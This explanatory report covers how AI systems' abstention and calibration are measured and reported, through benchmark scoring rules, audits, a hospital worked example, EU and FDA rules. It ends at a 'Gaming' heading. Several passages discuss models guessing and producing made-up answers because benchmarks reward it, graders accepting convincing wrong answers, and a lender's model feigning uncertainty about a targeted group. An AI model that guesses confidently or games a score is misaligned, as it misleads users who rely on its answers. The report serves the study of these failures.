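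A lender may not want to show its model to an auditor, so the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. The lender first commits to one model so that it can't substitute another during the audit. It then proves that this model produced the confidence value for each reference case, that each case went into the right bin and that every bin is within the tolerance. The auditor learns whether the model passed but nothing else about its internal parameters.

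For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a larger model that predicts age from photographs of faces, the estimated time was 333 seconds per case, or almost four days for 1,000. Auditing a large language model this way would therefore take a great deal of computing time at present.

The audit can't detect false uncertainty about people who are missing from the reference data. If 2.2% of applicants are targets, a representative set of 1,000 cases contains only about 22 of them, and a set that undersamples them may contain almost none. An auditor who collects the data independently can prevent the lender from choosing easy cases, but this costs more than using the lender's own data.

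Even with good reference data, a bin can mix targeted people with others. If 100 targeted applicants with 60% confidence and 94% accuracy share a bin with 900 others with 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the gap for the whole bin is only 3.4 points. Testing the targeted group separately would reveal its 34-point gap, but the auditor would have to know which group to test.

Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate rather than proof of bad intent, because models are often poorly calibrated by accident. A lender can also pass the audit and still treat a group unfairly. If it never collected enough data about the group, its model may be genuinely uncertain about the group's members, and the audit will not flag this. The proof covers only the model that the lender committed to, so a regulator needs separate assurance that the same model handles real applications.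 The audit also checks only the confidence scores, so a lender with a perfectly calibrated model could still give some of its "uncertain" applicants a slower or harsher review than others.

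## How public tests score abstention

People choosing a model often start with its scores on public tests, called benchmarks. Most benchmarks give no credit for answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, who argue that this rewards guessing, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Their tasks range from answering graduate-level science questions to repairing real software, but their main scores all count responses as right or wrong.

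In WildBench, a language model rates each response from 1 to 10. An abstention can earn some credit, but it may score lower than a "fair" response that contains made-up facts. Language models also grade the answers in Omni-MATH, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam, and they occasionally mark a convincing wrong answer as correct, which slightly raises the expected score from guessing.

Adding a separate test for made-up answers may not change much. Kalai and colleagues contrast this problem with that of a chatbot that opens too many replies with "Certainly". One extra test can fix that habit, because dropping the word hardly affects other scores. But a model that abstains more often scores lower on all nine of these benchmarks, and that loss can easily outweigh a gain on one new test.

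### Telling the model how errors count

Kalai and colleagues would keep the existing benchmarks but turn them into open rubrics, in which each question comes with its scoring rule. For example, a question might include an instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses three points, a right answer earns one and "I don't know" earns zero. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine also deduct marks for wrong answers, as the American SAT and GRE used to.

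The penalty for a wrong answer can be somewhat arbitrary as long as the model is told what it is. If the penalty is hidden, no model can be best under every penalty unless it is always right, because a model that abstains often enough for a penalty of 9 will abstain too often when the penalty is 1.

Kalai and colleagues tried open rubrics on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. According to *Reproducing the experiments*, the guide to their code, they tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also gave each model the questions without any scoring rule and scored those answers at all four penalties. They then added a consistency check, which asks the model twice and replaces its answer with "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. The experiment cost $2,779, including grading, so expense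 is a weak reason to avoid open rubrics on tests like this one.

When scored by accuracy, the consistency check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.71 to 0.61, because it withheld right answers to about one question in ten and accuracy gives no credit for preventing errors. Under the open rubric, which states how answers are scored, the same check raised the score from 0.71 to 0.73. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check.

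Some scores were negative at high penalties. A model that answers every question and gets 71% right scores 0.42 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, −0.16 when it is 3 and −1.90 when it is 9, while a model that never answers scores 0 at every penalty.

Real users rarely state a threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug interaction does not add that a wrong answer will lose nine points, so a model could do well on open rubrics and still guess in ordinary conversations. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the problem, the application and the users, which they say makes it impractical for a general test. A company that builds a product on a model can put a threshold in the model's standing instructions. For everyone else, results without a stated rule are more relevant, so a benchmark should publish results both with and without one.

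### The F-score on SimpleQA

SimpleQA already recorded abstentions. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for a public version of the test, lists the shares of questions answered correctly, answered incorrectly and not attempted. It also lists accuracy on the attempted questions and an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of that figure and accuracy on all questions. The F-score simplifies to:

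$$F=\frac{2\times\text{right answers as a share of all questions}}{1+\text{coverage}}$$

The F-score gives some credit for caution. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini and answered only about half as many questions, but its F-score, calculated from the published figures, is higher (30% compared with 24%).

But the F-score still rewards a lot of guessing. Answering one more question raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. With an F-score of 30%, gpt-5-thinking-mini would gain by answering any question it had more than a 15% chance of getting right. This threshold never goes above 50%, even for a nearly perfect model, which is far too low for a use where one error cancels out nine right answers.

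### AA-Omniscience and its "hallucination rate"

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark whose main score penalizes wrong answers. Its authors work for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or removes ambiguous ones. For instance, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

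The models must answer from memory, without web search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident and adds that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The rubric is only partly open, because the prompt does not specify how much worse a wrong answer is.

Another language model then sorts the answers into four categories. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an answer that admits to not knowing the value counts as not attempted. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is:

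$$\text{Index}=100\times\frac{\text{right}-\text{wrong}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The error penalty is 1, so by Chow's rule a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. Partially correct answers score zero, the same as abstentions. A model that never answered would also score zero and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues consider this a limitation but a rare problem in practice, because even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

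The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

$$\text{Hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partially correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator of the hallucination rate is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. Suppose a model gets 61.6% of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 49.8%. It did not answer the other 38.4% correctly, and 49.8% of 38.4% is 19.1%, so it answered about 19% of all questions wrongly. Its index is 61.6 − 19.1, or about 42. Its selective error rate is between 19% and 24%, depending on how many of the remaining responses were partially correct. Reading 49.8% as the share of the model's answers that were false would overstate that share by a factor of two or more.

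*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrongly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to 142% of the answers. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, or 46% of the total. The model was therefore wrong on about 40% of all questions, which fits the index of 13 in the same article.

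The next table shows four models from the original test in November 2025. The last three columns are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates, and the final column leaves out partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Index | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 | 46% |
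| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |

In its launch article for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis praised Claude 4.5 Haiku for having the lowest hallucination rate, less than a third of GPT-5's. Yet a definite answer from Haiku was about as likely to be wrong as one from GPT-5. Haiku abstained far more often, but it could also answer far fewer questions correctly, so more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. The hallucination rate measures how a model behaves when it cannot give a correct answer, which is more useful to a developer than to a user deciding whether to believe an answer.

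A nearly perfect model can also score badly on hallucination rate. If it answers 99% of the questions correctly and the other 1% wrongly, its rate is 100%.

### How the leaders change with the measure

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis made its *AA-Omniscience* test harder by removing questions that had become too easy. The table compares the leaders on an earlier *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with those on the current one, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

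| Measure | Leader on the earlier board | Leader on version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Omniscience Index | GPT-6 Astra, 44 | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

On the earlier board, each measure had a different leader. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate. On version 1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 takes the top three places for both the index and accuracy, at different reasoning settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is not in the top three on any measure.

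Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, given its index of 67 and accuracy of 79%. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 57%, compared with 4% for the two Gemini 4 models. The Gemini models answered at most 4% of the questions wrongly, but they can't have answered more than about two thirds correctly, or their index would have put them in the top three.

Which model is better depends on the error penalty. Fable 5.2 is better at a penalty of 1, which the index uses. At a penalty of 3, its score would be about 43, and a Gemini 4 model that got half of the questions right would beat it. At a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, while a Gemini 4 model would score above zero with as few as 27% right. These calculations assume the models would give the same answers whatever the penalty. With an open rubric, Fable 5.2 might abstain more and score higher.

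Memorization does not seem to explain the scores. Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original questions, so any developer could train on them. But when it compared the public and private questions in version 1.1 across 86 models, the scores were almost identical, averaging 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

### Scoring at many penalties

In September 2026, Ravikumar proposed that benchmarks publish scores over a range of penalties instead of using one penalty for everybody. Benchmarks would also count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and report calibration figures and the abstention rate for different kinds of questions.

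Any scheme with fixed rewards for a right answer, an abstention and an error ranks models exactly as some error penalty does, provided that a right answer earns more than abstaining and an error earns no more than abstaining. For example, suppose a test gives two points for a right answer, one for abstaining and none for an error. Subtracting one point from each gives 1, 0 and −1, so the test ranks models as a penalty of 1 does. A reader therefore only has to find the penalty that fits their use.

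Ravikumar rescored SimpleQA results from 2024 to show the effect. The models are long out of date, but the table still shows how rankings can change. Scores are in points per 100 questions, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
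| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5% | 36.9% | 39.6% | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% | 19.3% | 75.0% | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |

GPT-4o is second on accuracy but sixth at a penalty of 1, behind a model that attempted only a quarter of the questions. At a penalty of 2, the two models that abstained most rank first and second, although they answered very few questions correctly. Every model in the table has a negative score at both penalties, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them all with a score of zero.

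A model outscores a program that always abstains only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts is above the threshold set by the penalty for wrong answers. The most accurate model here, o1-preview, reached 47.0%, which is below the 50% required at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 0.5, the threshold falls to 33%, and four of the models would have had positive scores. Publishing results for the whole range of penalties therefore shows the penalty at which each model stops outscoring that program.

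Rescoring old answers keeps each model's behaviour fixed, so the table cannot show how o1-preview would have done if its prompt had stated the penalty, or if an operator had withheld its least confident answers. To measure the effect of withholding answers, a benchmark would have to collect a confidence score with every answer and draw the risk-coverage curve.

#### Accuracy on attempted questions

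FACTS, Google's leaderboard for factual accuracy, reports accuracy on both attempted questions and all questions. Readers can use these figures to calculate a score at whatever penalty they choose, so FACTS already provides much of what Ravikumar asks for. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and was right on 55.7% of all questions and 64.3% of those it attempted. It was therefore wrong on about 31% of all questions, and would score about 25 points at a penalty of 1 and −37 at a penalty of 3.

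#### Calibration on very hard questions

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, gives no credit for abstaining but reports calibration error. Its measure resembles expected calibration error (ECE), but it takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of their average, so large gaps count for more. In the results published with the test, most models had errors above 70% because they answered with high confidence and were usually wrong.

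Calibration error can fall even if a model becomes no more aware of its limits. A model that always states 90% confidence has a calibration error of 82 points if it gets 8% of the questions right, but only 15 points if it gets 75% right. As models improve on the exam, their calibration errors will tend to fall for this reason alone. The measure also doesn't show whether a model would abstain if it could.

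Ravikumar proposes that benchmarks add a strictly proper score, such as the Brier score, for the questions a model chooses to answer, and that they specify how they calculate expected calibration error. For generated text, they would also specify where the confidence score comes from. The calibration figures would be used to check whether a model's abstentions reflect its real chances of being right, and would not affect the ranking.

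### Which questions a model declines

Two models with the same accuracy on attempted questions can be useful for very different purposes. If both are right on 85% of the questions they attempt, a model that abstains on 5% of all questions gets 81% of them right and 14% wrong, while one that abstains on 40% gets 51% right and 9% wrong. These totals still do not show whether a model abstains on the questions it should.

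Abstention is easiest to score when no model in the same situation could answer the question. Ravikumar's example is asking for the current time in a village when the model has no clock or search tool. It is much harder to decide whether a model should have declined an obscure question that has an answer, because that depends on what the model knows. For those questions, he suggests grouping them by subject or observed difficulty, estimating results from repeated attempts, and publishing the margin of error when groups are close.

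He also wants abstention rates reported separately for different languages and groups of people. A higher rate in Swahili may be appropriate if the model knows less in Swahili, but not if it declines Swahili questions when it would answer equally difficult ones in English. Benchmarks should therefore compare questions of equal difficulty, as Grimbly did for African languages, and report accuracy on attempted questions for each group.

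AA-Omniscience reports results for each of its six subject areas. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. The public chart scales each model's score in a subject relative to the other models' scores. A hospital can use the chart to see which model does best on health questions, but it needs the unscaled results to judge whether that model is good enough.

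### What reform would take

Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key are a problem under any of these scoring rules. Ravikumar cites a review that found errors in about 6.5% of questions in the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and in 57% of its virology questions. A model that declines a faulty question scores lower than one that happens to repeat the mistake in the key. A corrected set of 5,700 questions exists.

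Tests also need a clear way for a model to abstain. Companies can train their own models to give a standard signal, but testers usually run freely available models with a fixed prompt. Unless that prompt includes instructions for abstaining, the companies' models will have an advantage. Ravikumar suggests publishing the new scores next to the old ones at first, which would keep results comparable with earlier years and show whether the rankings change.

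Ravikumar goes further and argues that models cannot become fully reliable without such reforms. Part of his argument rests on a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that answer consistently however someone words a question. Such a system must make infinitely many errors on some kinds of problems, including some in basic arithmetic, unless it can in effect say "I don't know". But Ravikumar does not claim that current language models have this consistency, so the theorem does not establish that they need new benchmarks. The argument from incentives is a stronger case for reform.

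The main objection to changing benchmarks is that developers have already improved abstention through training. Ravikumar accepts that training has helped when a model has low confidence, but doubts that it helps when a model is confident in a wrong answer. He would stop calling reform necessary if training alone brought errors below 10% on a test of unanswerable questions.

Results on AA-Omniscience partly support both sides. The highest index score rose from 5 in November 2025 to 67 on the harder version a year later, but most of that gain came from more correct answers. The top model's accuracy rose from 36% to 79%, while its hallucination rate also rose, from 48% to about 57%, although the two sets of questions differ. Gemini 4's hallucination rate of 4% shows that a developer can get a leading model to stop guessing on most questions it cannot answer, even while most popular tests still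 reward guesses.

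## Reporting the tradeoff for a system in use

A benchmark can help a hospital choose a model, but it cannot show how the finished system will work there. The hospital sets its own threshold, receives its own mix of cases and has limited staff to handle the cases on which the system abstains. Ravikumar accepts that even reformed benchmarks would not quantify the risks of a particular use. The people who run a system therefore have to measure its performance on their own cases and publish the results.

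Suppose the 1,000 cases in the earlier worked example are family doctors' letters referring patients to a hospital. A program sorts the letters into ten queues, one of them for suspected cancer. About 1,000 letters arrive each week, and staff need five minutes to sort each one the program withholds. Before relying on the program, the hospital runs it in the background for a week while specialists check every result.

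### Setting the operating point

The hospital should decide how many errors it can tolerate before it sees the test results. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the program achieves. It also needs separate limits for errors that do different kinds of harm. A letter in the wrong ordinary queue may delay an appointment by a few days, but a suspected-cancer letter in an ordinary queue could delay a diagnosis by weeks. The hospital therefore requires that at most 4% of the program's answers are wrong, and that at most 5% of the suspected-cancer letters the program sorts end up in another queue.

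A sensible starting point for such limits is the performance of the current system. The hospital's staff put about 5% of letters in the wrong queue, so a limit of 4% requires the program to do slightly better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposes something similar for medical devices that use AI, in draft guidance announced in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). FDA recommends that manufacturers set their success criteria before the study and justify them clinically. It also recommends that they compare a diagnostic device with a clinician, another validated device or standard care, using the same patients.

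The people accountable for the harm should set the limits. In a hospital, that means senior clinicians, preferably with patients involved. The vendor should supply the test results but not set the limits, because a program that answers more letters is easier to sell. A department whose budget depends on saving staff time should not set them either.

The staff can review 480 letters in the 40 hours they have each week, so the program also has to sort at least 52% of the letters itself. The hospital can then look for a threshold that meets both requirements.

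| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers | 95% upper bound | Review time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 40% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 50 hours | Too much review |
| 90% | 60% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 33 hours | Meets both limits |
| 75% | 80% | 6.8% | 8.4% | 17 hours | Too many errors |
| 50% | 90% | 10.4% | 12.3% | 8 hours | Too many errors |

The hospital compares its 4% limit with the upper bound, not the observed rate, and tests the thresholds in a preset order from strict to loose. Only the 90% threshold passes. At that threshold, the staff are busy for about five sixths of their time, which leaves some room for weeks with more letters than usual.

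The limit for suspected cancer is harder to check. Only 40 of the 600 letters the program sorted were about suspected cancer, and it put one of them in the wrong queue. That is 2.5%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 13%, so the true rate could be far above the limit. The hospital therefore takes 300 older suspected-cancer letters from its archive. The program sorts 200 of these and misplaces three, or 1.5%, with a 95% interval from 0.3% to 4.3%. This shows that the program meets the limit, provided the archive letters are a fair sample and not a collection of obvious cases. Severe errors are usually rare in an ordinary sample, so most operators will need an extra test like this one.

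### When no threshold meets both limits

If the staff had only 20 hours a week, they could sort 240 letters, so the program would have to handle at least 76%. But at 80% coverage it gets 6.8% of its answers wrong, and no threshold meets both limits.

The hospital could use the program for only some of the letters. Say 700 letters come from clinics in the north of its area, which send them electronically, and 300 come from clinics in the south, which send scanned paper. The program sorts 480 of the northern letters at the 90% threshold, leaving 220 for the staff, or 18 hours of work. If the hospital uses the program only for northern letters, this fits. But the plan works only if the southern clinics already have another way to get their letters sorted. The hospital also chose the northern letters after seeing the results, so it should confirm the figures on a new week of letters.

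Adding reviewers is simpler. About 13 more hours a week would make the 90% threshold workable again.

Improving the model takes longer. To meet the 4% limit at 80% coverage, the program can make at most 22 errors in its 800 most confident answers, and it now makes 54. Recalibration alone would not help, because the same 800 letters would stay at the top of the ranking.

If the hospital can't do any of these things, it should not deploy the program. An operator who has already paid for a system may prefer to raise the error limit. That is legitimate only if the people who set the limit would have accepted the higher figure before the test. The operator should also disclose the change in the published report.

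### What to publish

Anyone who publishes a single figure for a system can choose the one that makes the system look best. The table lists what an adequate report contains and how leaving out each item could mislead a reader.

| Item | What could mislead the reader without it |
| --- | --- |
| The cases, their dates and the system's version | Results from easy cases, old cases or a different version |
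| Threshold and coverage | A low error rate that comes from answering very little |
| Selective and marginal error rates, with intervals | The lower of the two rates presented as "the" error rate, or a lucky result from a small test |
| Severe errors, counted separately | A few disasters lost among many harmless answers |
| The whole risk-coverage curve | A threshold that looks good only because nobody can see the alternatives |
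| The assumed cost of an error | A value judgement presented as a technical setting |
| Coverage and error rates by group | Long waits or frequent errors in one group, hidden by the average |
| Who handled the withheld cases, and with what result | Withheld cases that look safe although nobody dealt with them |
| What will trigger recalibration | Old figures quoted for a system that has since changed |

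Coverage is the easiest item to get wrong, because some cases drop out before they reach the model. The FDA describes two hypothetical phone apps, A and B, that look for a skin disease in photographs. Both use the same diagnostic model, but A rejects more photographs for poor quality. A will probably seem more accurate, because many of the photographs that only A rejects are usable but hard to diagnose.

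Suppose each app receives the same 1,000 photographs, of which 100 show the disease.

| | App A | App B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of the disease that the app rejects | 40 | 10 |
| Disease found in the photographs it accepts | 57 of 60 (95%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Disease found if every rejected photograph counts as a miss | 57 of 100 (57%) | 81 of 100 (81%) |

The FDA recommends checking what share of cases a quality filter discards and then recalculating the results as if the device had failed on all of them. This recalculation reverses the ranking of the two apps. It is deliberately pessimistic, because a doctor may still find the disease in a rejected photograph. A developer testing an app usually has no better figure, but an operator can find out what happened to the patients whose photographs were rejected, and should report those outcomes as well.

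Severe errors should also be reported as a share of the cases they could affect. One misplaced cancer letter among 600 answers is an error rate of 0.2%, but the rate for patients with suspected cancer is one in 40, or 2.5%.

### A specimen report

The hospital's report could look like this. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Item | Result |
| --- | --- |
| System and use | Version 3.2 of a program that sorts referral letters into ten queues |
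| Cases | All 1,000 letters received from 7 to 13 September 2026 |
| Threshold | 90% confidence |
| Coverage | 600 of 1,000 (60%; 57% to 63%) |
| Selective error rate | 14 of 600 (2.3%; 1.3% to 3.9%) |
| Marginal error rate | 14 of 1,000 (1.4%; 0.8% to 2.3%) |
| Severe errors | 1 of 40 suspected-cancer letters (2.5%; 0.1% to 13%), and 3 of 200 in an extra test (1.5%; 0.3% to 4.3%) |
| Risk-coverage curve | 1.0% wrong at 40% coverage, 2.3% at 60%, 6.8% at 80%, 10.4% at 90% and 16.4% at 100% |
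| Assumed cost | One wrong answer cancels out nine right ones |
| Northern clinics | 480 of 700 letters answered (69%), 8 wrong (1.7%; 0.7% to 3.3%) |
| Southern clinics | 120 of 300 letters answered (40%), 6 wrong (5.0%; 1.9% to 10.6%) |
| Withheld letters | Staff sorted all 400 in 33 hours and got 20 wrong (5.0%; 3.1% to 7.6%) |
| Program and staff together | 34 of 1,000 wrong (3.4%; 2.4% to 4.7%) |
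| Triggers for recalibration | A new model version; coverage below 55% or above 65% in any week; ten or more errors in a monthly check of 200 answers |

For comparison, staff sorting every letter themselves would take 83 hours and make about 50 errors.

The row for the southern clinics shows that the program sorts only 40% of their letters and gets 5.0% of those wrong. This is above the hospital's 4% limit, but the totals don't show it. Having staff handle the 120 letters it sorts would take ten more hours and bring the weekly total to 43, three more than the hospital has. The hospital has to find those three hours, ask the southern clinics to send letters electronically, or explain why it accepts a higher error rate for their patients.

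An operator also has to choose triggers that respond to real changes without constant false alarms. With 1,000 letters a week, chance alone will seldom move coverage by more than three points, so a shift of five points is worth investigating. A monthly check of 200 answers will find ten or more errors about one month in 50 if the error rate stays at 2.3%, and about nine months in ten if it triples. The hospital needs both triggers because new errors that the program makes with its usual confidence will not show up in coverage.

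### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use in hiring and some that form part of medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, each high-risk system must come with instructions for the organization that uses it. The instructions must state the accuracy users can expect, the metrics behind it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also describe how people are to oversee the system and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups.

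The European Commission's *Article 15* adds that accuracy must be "appropriate" but gives no figure, and it leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), from the European think tank CERRE, examines the open questions about both articles. It attributes much of the difficulty to the law's scope, since the same wording has to cover very different technologies and uses.

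Neither article mentions coverage or abstention. If the hospital's program counted as high-risk, its maker could declare an accuracy of 97.7% and leave out the 400 letters the program did not sort. A regulator might object that Article 13 requires "complete, correct and clear" information, and a buyer who learned about the 400 letters only after installing the program would surely agree. But the maker could reply that it had declared an accuracy level and a metric, as Article 15 requires. The Commission has to issue guidelines on how to apply these articles, and it could settle the matter by asking makers to report coverage with every accuracy figure.

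The rules on human oversight do not fill this gap. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. These requirements concern the answers a system gives, and the article sets none for cases without an answer, such as how soon somebody must look at them.

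It does contain one strict rule about handing cases to people. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example from their face, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, so the permitted coverage is in effect zero. The rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

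None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU says the technical standards and the national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

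A system already on the market when the Act's requirements start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Some private companies could therefore keep using an older system for years without receiving the accuracy figures that the Act requires for new ones.

### FDA's draft guidance

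The FDA's draft is much closer to the specimen. It covers most of the same material, though it is not binding and uses terms from medical testing instead of selective prediction.

| Item | AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | FDA draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases | Details of the test data, when appropriate | Sources, study sites and sample size |
| Coverage | Not mentioned | Share of cases that a quality filter discards |
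| Error rates | Accuracy and its metrics | Several metrics, all with confidence intervals |
| Severe errors | Known risks, but no rates | Missed cases and false alarms shown separately |
| Risk-coverage curve | Not mentioned | Results at each operating point the device offers |
| Cost of errors | Not mentioned | How the maker chose the operating points |
| Groups | When appropriate | Yes, at each operating point |
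| Withheld cases | Not mentioned | Worst-case calculation, but no results from whoever takes over |
| Recalibration | Maintenance and planned changes | Monitoring and plans for updates |

Some devices let a hospital choose among several operating points. The FDA recommends that the labelling explain when each is suitable and how users can tell which one is active. A published error rate applies only to the threshold at which it was measured, so if an administrator lowers the threshold to clear a backlog, the doctors who use the device need to know that the figures in the manual no longer apply.

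For devices that give a risk score, the FDA suggests calibration plots and decision curve analysis, which shows how useful the score is under different assumptions about the relative harm of missed cases and false alarms. Decision curve analysis is close to publishing results for many error penalties. The FDA also says that an estimate without its statistical uncertainty is generally not acceptable as a study's main result.

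The draft has two important gaps. FDA's advice about discarded cases covers filters that reject poor-quality input, but not devices that withhold an answer because their confidence is low. The same worst-case calculation would work for those devices. FDA also recommends, for some devices, testing how well people perform with the device's help, but the draft does not say that a test of a device that abstains would have to include the cases it hands over.

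The law firm Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* explains that FDA expects manufacturers to actively monitor for changes in performance and address them. These changes may not be obvious to users, and security threats are one possible cause.

Almost two years after publication, the guidance is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA has made the final version one of its top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments.

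The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes the FDA framework's main idea, which is to judge a device's risk by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The Chamber supports this approach but warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Independence corresponds roughly to coverage, and seriousness to the error penalty. More errors are acceptable from a device that drafts a note for a doctor to check than from one that orders a drug by itself. The framework would be more useful if a manufacturer could lower a device's risk rating by showing that the device withholds doubtful outputs and that someone reliably deals with them.

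### An eye-screening device that reports its coverage

Eye screening offers an early example of good practice. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without needing a doctor to interpret them, and the FDA authorized it in 2018. In the trial that supported the decision, the program's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. The published results reported these figures alongside the share of patients whose images the program could grade, which was 96.1%.

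That third figure is a kind of coverage that a clinic can use for planning. If 1,000 patients come for screening, about 39 will need to be examined another way. A clinic should still measure its own rate, since the share of usable images depends on its patients and staff.

The headline figure covers only image quality. When an image is good enough, the program gives a result even when the case is borderline, so the trial's results do not show how many errors a stricter threshold would have prevented. The figure also does not show how many of the patients without a result later saw an eye specialist.

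### Voluntary guidance and system cards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Organizations that follow it are meant to decide how much risk they will tolerate, document a system's "knowledge limits", and show that the system can fail safely beyond them. Abstention with a reliable handoff is one way to fail safely. But the framework doesn't set a risk tolerance or call for coverage figures, so two organizations could follow it and publish nothing a reader could compare.

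Medical journals have more specific guidelines for the studies they publish. STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, includes an item on how researchers handled results that were neither positive nor negative. CONSORT-AI, for clinical trials of AI, has items on how researchers handled poor or missing input data and whether they analyzed the system's errors. A reader can often work out coverage from this information. But it comes from a finished study, and a hospital that later buys the system may use a different threshold.

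Companies that develop general-purpose models publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's comparison of the rates of right answers, errors and abstentions for gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini came from such a card in 2025. These results are useful to a buyer, but they concern a test of trivia-like questions. The developer cannot report the threshold that a law firm will choose, the firm's cases, or what its lawyers do with a withheld answer. It could publish a risk-coverage curve for each confidence score that customers can obtain from the model, on tests in several subjects, which would give each customer a starting point for its own measurements.

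### Objections to publishing

#### Commercial secrecy

Coverage and error rates reveal almost nothing about how a model works, though a company may not want competitors to see where its system is weak. FDA already publishes summaries for most of the devices it authorizes. Its draft asks manufacturers to use these summaries to describe their test data and the statistical confidence of the predictions, while leaving out trade secrets. The cryptographic audit by Rabanser and colleagues shows that a regulator can check calibration without seeing the model, at least for small models. An operator such as a hospital has a weaker claim to secrecy, because the cases are its own patients.

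#### Gaming

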